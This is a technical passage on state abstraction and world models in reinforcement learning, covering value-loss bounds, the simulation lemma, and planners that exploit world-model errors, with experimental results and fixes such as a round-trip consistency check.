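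Training on more tasks is a less formal way to do the same thing, but the evidence that it helps is weak when rewards change. In the Meta-World experiments, MuZero did worse on its first attempts at new tasks after training on 45 tasks than after training on 10. It had also learned the 45 training tasks less well, so this result doesn't show that variety is harmful. The evidence for variety is clearer when only the layout changes, as in the Procgen experiments.

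### A correlation that stops holding

A robot whose model leaves out the lamp can still guess the lamp's state from the door's. If the two states go from matching 99% of the time to 50%, the robot's error rate rises from 1% to 50%.

The robot can cause this change itself. Its best policy for the first task is to open the door and then toggle the lamp on every step, so once it starts work, the lamp matches the open door only half the time. A model trained on recordings of people would then become wrong.

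The change can also make dropping the lamp the wrong choice. Suppose the expected penalty from questions about it, $qc$, is $4L$, where $L$ is the penalty for storing one bit. Before the change, the penalty per moment is $0.04L$ for guessing and $0.08L$ for storing, so dropping the lamp is the right choice. Afterward, it is $2L$ for guessing and $L$ for storing.

A robot that can still see the lamp can detect the change with a few checks. In ten checks at random moments, the chance of two or more mismatches is about 99% if the match rate has fallen to 50%, and 0.4% if it is still 99%. Designers can also test for the problem in advance by switching the lamp without touching the door and measuring the model's errors.

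Detailed models can also fail, because they may learn relationships that don't hold in new conditions. A model that includes the lamp doesn't have to infer its state, but it may learn to predict the door from the lamp. In the experiments on causal dynamics learning, models that used every variable became much less accurate when irrelevant markers moved to unfamiliar positions. Similarly, forecasts of unprecedented storms may rely on patterns that hold only in milder ones. Including a variable helps only if the model also learns what does and doesn't depend on it.

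### Small errors over a long future

Even a good approximation can lead to poor decisions if its errors accumulate. Abel and colleagues proved a limit on this loss for rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose the abstraction merges two states only if, for every action, their best achievable values differ by at most $\varepsilon$. If the agent follows the policy that is best in the simplified model, $\pi_\phi$, its loss in the real environment is at most

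$$V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $V^*$ is the best achievable value.

The discount factor enters the proof twice. Merging states adds an error of up to $\varepsilon$ at each step of the value calculation, for a total of at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The planner may overrate a bad action by this amount and underrate a good one by the same amount, so a single choice can lose up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in value. The agent can repeat the mistake on every step, which divides the maximum loss by $1-\gamma$ again.

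With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound is 2, a fifth of the highest possible value of 10. With $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 200, but the highest possible value is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. *A Foundational Theory of Quantitative Abstraction* (2025) gives a smaller bound, $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, for states merged by their bisimulation distance. That distance includes future differences, so it is harder for two states to be within $\varepsilon$ of each other.

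Merging similar states in a chain can break the guarantee. If 101 states have values of 9.00, 9.01, and so on up to 10.00, each is within 0.01 of its neighbor, but merging every pair of neighbors puts the states with values 9 and 10 in the same group. The thesis avoids this by dividing the range of values into intervals of width $\varepsilon$ and grouping two states only if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. This can require up to $2^{|A|}$ times as many groups as the best possible grouping, or eight times as many with three actions.

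The actual loss can also appear suddenly. In the thesis's experiments, the agent's reward fell gradually as $\varepsilon$ increased in randomly generated environments. But in Taxi, where the agent must deliver a passenger, performance was stable up to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.02 and then dropped sharply. Once the abstraction had merged states that the agent needed to tell apart to reach the goal, the agent could no longer earn any reward.

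Detailed models accumulate errors too. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, studied a model that has the same states as the environment but slightly wrong transitions. If the model puts at most a share $\delta$ of the probability on the wrong next states, and its rewards are correct, its error in valuing any policy is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\delta)}.$$

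The table shows the result when the model misplaces 1% of the probability on each step.

| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Largest error | Share of highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.83 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 49.7 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 91% |

This bound is the smallest possible, because a simple example reaches it. Suppose an agent stays forever in a state with a reward of 1 per step, but its model predicts a 1% chance on each step of moving to a state with a reward of 0 forever. The model's prediction for the next step is off by only 1 percentage point, but its predicted chance that the agent is still in the rewarding state after 69 steps is only about 50%.

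A one-step test can therefore miss this failure. A better test compares predicted and actual total rewards over increasingly long periods. An agent that plans with the flawed model can lose up to twice the error in the formula in total reward compared with the best policy, because the model may undervalue that policy and overvalue the one it recommends.

### Plans that exploit the model's errors

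A planner searches for the plan with the best predicted outcome, which favors plans the model overrates as well as plans that are actually good. Suppose 300 plans are equally good and the model's errors in rating them follow a bell curve. On average, the plan that looks best will be overrated by almost three standard deviations. With ten plans, the figure is about 1.5.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) shows that refining a plan for longer can make it less likely to succeed, even as the outcome predicted by the world model improves. This happened in several released world models, including DINO-WM on the Wall task, in which an agent has to go through a door between two rooms. The planner refined its plan in rounds, sampling 300 action sequences in each, and the researchers carried out the current plan after every round. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds,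 then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted outcomes kept improving. In one case, the final plan after 30 rounds left the agent on the wrong side of the wall, although the model predicted that it would reach the goal.

This procedure also tests for the failure. It measures how often the final plan fails on problems that the planner solved in at least one round. This rate was between 14% and 68% in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner, and at most 8% in the other six. Scores based on the model's own predictions barely distinguished the failed plans from the successful ones, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted futures looked right.

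Tian and colleagues traced the problem on Wall to faulty training data. The agent moved two units in the images for each unit of action, but only one in the recorded positions. The model therefore underestimated how far an action would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. The table compares success rates on Wall without replanning.

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
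| Limit actions to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Add the round-trip check | 76% |
| Retrain with corrected positions | 82% |

The round-trip check uses a small network to estimate, from two successive predicted states, the total of the five actions between them. It then penalizes plans whose actions don't add up to that total. For example, if a plan's actions add up to 10 units of movement but the predicted states are consistent with only 6, the planner ranks the plan lower. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time, but it lowered success from 100% to 92% on a maze task.

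Disagreement among models is a common estimate of uncertainty, and using it here prevented some failures but left many. Models trained on the same faulty records will probably share some errors, so their predictions can agree and still be wrong. For the same reason, disagreement won't reveal that the lamp is missing if all five models omit it from their abstractions.

Letting the agent see the result and replan was more effective on Wall. With searches of only ten rounds, it solved 88% of the problems by its second plan, and adding the check raised this only to 89%. On the cube task, however, adding the check to replanning raised success from 70% to 81%. Replanning also works only if the agent can recover from its first plan, which a robot can't do if it has already broken the mug.

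Visual detail doesn't prevent this failure. DINO-WM represents far more detail than LeWorldModel, yet it later failed on more than half of the Wall problems it had solved. The model has to be accurate about the plans that the search will find, which may be unlike anything in its training data.

### Refining the model after an error

An agent can also use its failures to find out what its abstraction is missing. Suppose a robot with the four-class model is learning to leave the room dark. The same action in the same class will sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not. If an action always has the same result in a given state, the class must contain states that the model should separate. The robot can then try splitting the class by each fact its sensors report, and only the lamp will explain the difference. If outcomes are partly random, the robot needs many trials to distinguish a missing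 variable from chance.

Experiments with Rosas's adaptive method and RoleWorld support this kind of refinement. But Rosas's method first had to use the full environment to measure the differences between states, and RoleWorld could choose only from roles it already had.

Neither tested the harder case of an encoder that has already discarded information about the lamp. The designers would then have to retrain the encoder on stored images or give the robot another way to observe the lamp.
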